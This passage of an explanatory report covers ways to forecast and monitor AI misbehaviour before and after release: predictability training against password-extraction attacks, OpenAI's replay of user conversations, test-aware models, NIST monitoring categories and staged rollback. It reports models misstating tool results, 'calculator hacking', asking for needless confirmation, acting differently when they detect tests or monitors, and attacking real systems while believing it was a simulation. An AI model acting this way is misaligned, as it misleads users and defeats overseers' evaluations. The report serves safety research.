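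Part of the error is chance, because the line is fitted to a handful of scores. The scores may also follow a curve rather than a line. The most serious problem is a rare kind of input that occurs in deployment but is missing from the test. If that kind of input is much more dangerous than the rest, the test scores won't reflect the danger, and no method of drawing the line will correct the forecast.

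Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, use the first to forecast the worst scores in the second, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the forecast's error.

The main experiment was a game in which a small language model had to keep a password secret. Optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training with the new method reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold on passwords not seen in training, roughly an eightfold reduction in the error itself. Ordinary safety training, which lowers the risk of each prompt, reduced the squared error less than sixfold. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross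 a grid that occasionally contained many traps. The new method cut the squared error 14-fold in that experiment, no better than training the agent to perform well.

Rewarding predictability alone would be dangerous, because a model that fails often is also predictable. In one run without safeguards, the forecasts improved while the highest chance of revealing a password rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. In the main experiments, the researchers blocked the direct incentive to raise any prompt's risk. They also sampled complete replies to check whether the model had learned to reveal the password later, where the risk score would not register it. The original model revealed it in 388 of 8,064 replies and the trained model in none.

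The results on real messages were more modest. An earlier attempt at the training had ruined the models' replies, but a gentler version cut the squared error to about a third and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of messages. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters. The test inputs were of the same kinds as the training inputs, so the method can make a known kind of rare attack easier to forecast, but there is no evidence yet that it works for a kind nobody has thought of.

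### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer with millions of existing users can test a new model on the conversations those users had with the old one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced this method in June, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the full results. The procedure has five steps:

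1. Take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, make the same measurements on real conversations and compare.

Because the sample is random, it includes ordinary uses that nobody would think to test. Developers still have to recognise misbehaviour in the replies, but they don't have to imagine the situation that causes it.

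Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. A GPT-5 model graded the replies. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It included only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers and conversations with attached files.

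The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. The table compares some of the April forecasts with what happened, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
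|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

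The method's best result is in the first row, where the simulation correctly predicted that the new model would misreport its tools about three times as often as the old one. In the last three rows, the simulation predicted that the rate would fall, but the actual rate rose.

### Did simulation beat simpler methods?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a test OpenAI already used, a set of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The comparison was possible for nine categories of harmful content over three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 (92 percent), and the difficult prompts predicted it in seven (54 percent).

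Those percentages are based on only 13 cases, and only four of them came from GPT-5.4, the release whose outcomes the team had not seen. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where every model passed every prompt, so the test could not show a change in either direction. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change a lot. The simulation was right about 20 of all 27 cases, and the difficult prompts were right about 16.

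A simpler method is to assume that every rate will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the study found no overall gain. Its large errors on made-up facts and calculator hacking outweighed its success on misreported tools.

OpenAI emphasises the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. The simulation came closer than an assumption of no change in eight of them. But this comparison favours the simulation, because assuming no change is certain to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in all 11. In the other nine categories, the simulation came closer in only three.

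Williams and colleagues also reported two mistakes that they found after seeing the outcomes. They had copied one GPT-5.2 rate as 74 instead of 267.7, and their calculation for the difficult prompts contained an error. Both mistakes had made the simulation look better than it was. After the corrections, the simulation still predicted exact rates slightly better than the difficult prompts did (p = 0.047), but the team no longer treats that result as confirmation of its original hypothesis. Because the team had registered its forecasts, readers can see how much the corrections mattered.

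### The calculator hacking error

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. Someone who sees that the model ran a search may wrongly think the answer comes from a web source.

Williams and colleagues found that their automated search of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations would have revealed this habit before release. It was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single, fairly common habit and doesn't show how well the search would find rarer ones.

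The simulation then underestimated how common the same habit would be in GPT-5.4. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer who relied on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved, when it was three times as common as in GPT-5.2.

### Where the errors came from

A simulation can go wrong because people ask the new model for different things (a distribution shift) or because the simulated surroundings differ from the real ones. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations after release. The model and conversations were the same, so any difference from the measured rate had to come from the surroundings. They then compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations, which isolated the effect of the change in conversations.

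Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated conditions and the real ones. Without those differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that the main cause was software that ran the model differently in the simulation than in ChatGPT, and has since fixed this. Only forecasts of later models will show whether the fix works.

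Tool use is harder to simulate, because a web search returns different results a month later and an agent working on a company's files may make hundreds of requests to other software. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the simulation is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses. In an experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, the team gave this second model the original session, a copy of the files as they were at the time, records of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services. The team then used a separate model to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. It labeled the simulated session as real 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Without the extra material, the figure was 11.6 percent.

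The change in conversations mattered less, but these releases were only months apart and the products were similar. A major new feature could cause a much larger change in what people ask for. In the typical category, rates also varied more from week to week within the life of a single model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during that time. The team concluded that it should probably have used only the most recent conversations.

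Outside researchers can't use private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used the public WildChat dataset instead, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. That is accurate enough for a rough independent check, even though the WildChat conversations are much older.

The same grading model produced both the forecasts and the measured rates. If it can't recognise some kind of deception, both figures will be too low and the forecast will look accurate. The graders also read the model's written reasoning to detect deception, so the measurements could become less accurate if future models reveal less of their reasoning.

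The simulation is not designed for very rare failures, and OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure any that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. At 100 million uses a day, a failure at exactly that rate would happen 500 times daily. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. For such failures, developers still need tests that look for the worst cases.

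### Models that recognise tests

Tests designed to provoke bad behaviour often look artificial, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 conversations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99 percent of the test prompts, the test will show a rate of one in 100,000, which is 100 times too low.

Current models are very good at recognising tests when asked to. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 a mixture of conversations and asked whether each was a test. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of the conversations from each group of standard tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests. Replayed conversations therefore seem to avoid most of the problem, since real people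 wrote the prompts for their own reasons.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that someone might be evaluating it in 26.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations. It never did so in tests of mathematics and programming, although it could identify nearly all of them when asked. Awareness of being tested is therefore likely to distort results most in tests of whether a model is trustworthy. OpenAI's alignment researchers write that it has already influenced the results of such tests.

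A drop in how often a model mentions that it might be in a test is hard to interpret. Forkast, a news site, reported that the evaluation group Apollo Research found such mentions in 16 percent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may identify possible tests less often, or it may only write about them less often.

Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. In Anthropic's hacking exercises, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. A model that assumes its actions in a test are harmless could behave worse in tests than in ordinary use, and could do real damage if it mistakes ordinary use for a test.

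### What monitoring has to find

Failures that are too rare to forecast, or that depend on new uses, have to be found after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March as AI 800-4, draws on three workshops with more than 200 participants and on 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six categories, which the table applies to the X-ray tool.

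| Category | Question | What a hospital could watch |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of cancers that the tool flags |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Whether flags arrive before a radiologist reads the image |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | How often radiologists overrule the tool, and why |
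| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to tamper with images or software |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | Use on patients it is not approved for |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether family doctors request fewer CT scans |

Detecting drift is an important task under functionality. The most direct way is to compare the system's outputs with the correct answers, but Rao, Keller and colleagues cite research showing that correct answers are often late, expensive or unavailable after deployment.

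For example, suppose the X-ray tool normally misses 10 percent of lung cancers and a new scanner raises this to 20 percent. A hospital that takes 1,000 X-rays a week for primary care patients will see about 14 lung cancers among them. The tool would miss one or two a week before the change and about three afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. Over five weeks it would miss about 14 instead of seven, which is fairly strong evidence of a problem. But if confirming who had cancer takes 15 weeks, the hospital will not have that evidence until about 20 weeks after the scanner arrived.

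Monitoring the input images can reveal a problem sooner than waiting for the final diagnoses. Software can detect on the first day that the images are grainier, but like any detector of unfamiliar inputs, it can't determine whether the diagnoses are affected. A sensible hospital would have radiologists check a sample as soon as the software detects a change.

Someone also has to decide how large a change calls for action. Participants in NIST's workshops wanted thresholds that would trigger a review, and asked whether organisations had recorded any baseline. Without a baseline from the first weeks of use, a hospital can't tell whether a 15 percent miss rate is new.

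Many questions people ask chatbots have no agreed correct answer, and the conversations are private. User feedback is a weak substitute for checking answers directly. Workshop participants warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. It may also be hard to reconstruct what an agent did from the records of separate computers and services. Some systems may behave well only while they detect a monitor, much as others behave well only in tests.

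Large-scale impacts are even harder to forecast, because a harm spread over thousands of people may not be visible in any one case, and incident databases tend to miss it.

The report records what practitioners find difficult and does not test which monitoring methods work. Its open questions include who should do the monitoring and who should fix the problems found. In the hospital, the supplier knows the model, the radiologists see the images, and another department may learn the final diagnosis. Unless someone is responsible for combining this information, each could reasonably assume that another is monitoring the model.

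### Staged release and rollback

Releasing a system in stages can limit the harm from failures that developers did not forecast. They first give it to a small group, watch what happens, and expand the release only if the results are acceptable. Otherwise, they can pause the release or return users to the previous version.

At 100 million uses a day, a failure that happens once in 200,000 uses would occur about 500 times on the first day of a full release. If the developer first sent 1 percent of uses to the new version, the failure would occur about five times that day, and the developer would have a good chance of seeing it while few people had experienced it. If the first million uses produced no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 in a million, compared with 3 in 10,000 from the original test. That bound would still allow up to 300 failures a day after full release.

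OpenAI reports that this approach worked internally with a new model designed for long tasks. After several incidents during use by its own staff, the company paused the deployment and rebuilt the safeguards. It added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately, because steps that each seem acceptable can together cause harm. OpenAI also turned the incidents into tests. It found that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use, which is better evidence than a good test score alone. The company has not published a comparison showing how much each change contributed.

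Developers can also restrict a model in stages. In its system card for GPT-5.6, a public document on the model's safety, OpenAI reported that the model took more actions users had not asked for, though still at a low rate. For the separate risk of cyberattacks, OpenAI began with strict safeguards that blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and planned to adjust them as it learned from real use. These safeguards also interfere with some harmless requests, which users can retry on a less capable model.

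A small release can't reveal every problem. The queue of waiting Waymo cars, for example, would not have formed in a trial with ten cars. The first users may be more careful or more expert than later ones. Harm that builds up over months, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, may not appear before the developer moves to the next stage.

A developer can roll back a model only if the old version is still available and someone has the authority to restore it quickly. OpenAI needed about a day to replace the flattering version of GPT-4o. Restoring an old model also doesn't undo what the new one has already done, such as deleting a file or giving someone bad medical advice. Full rollback is impossible for open-weight models, because the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make people stop using the copies they have already downloaded.
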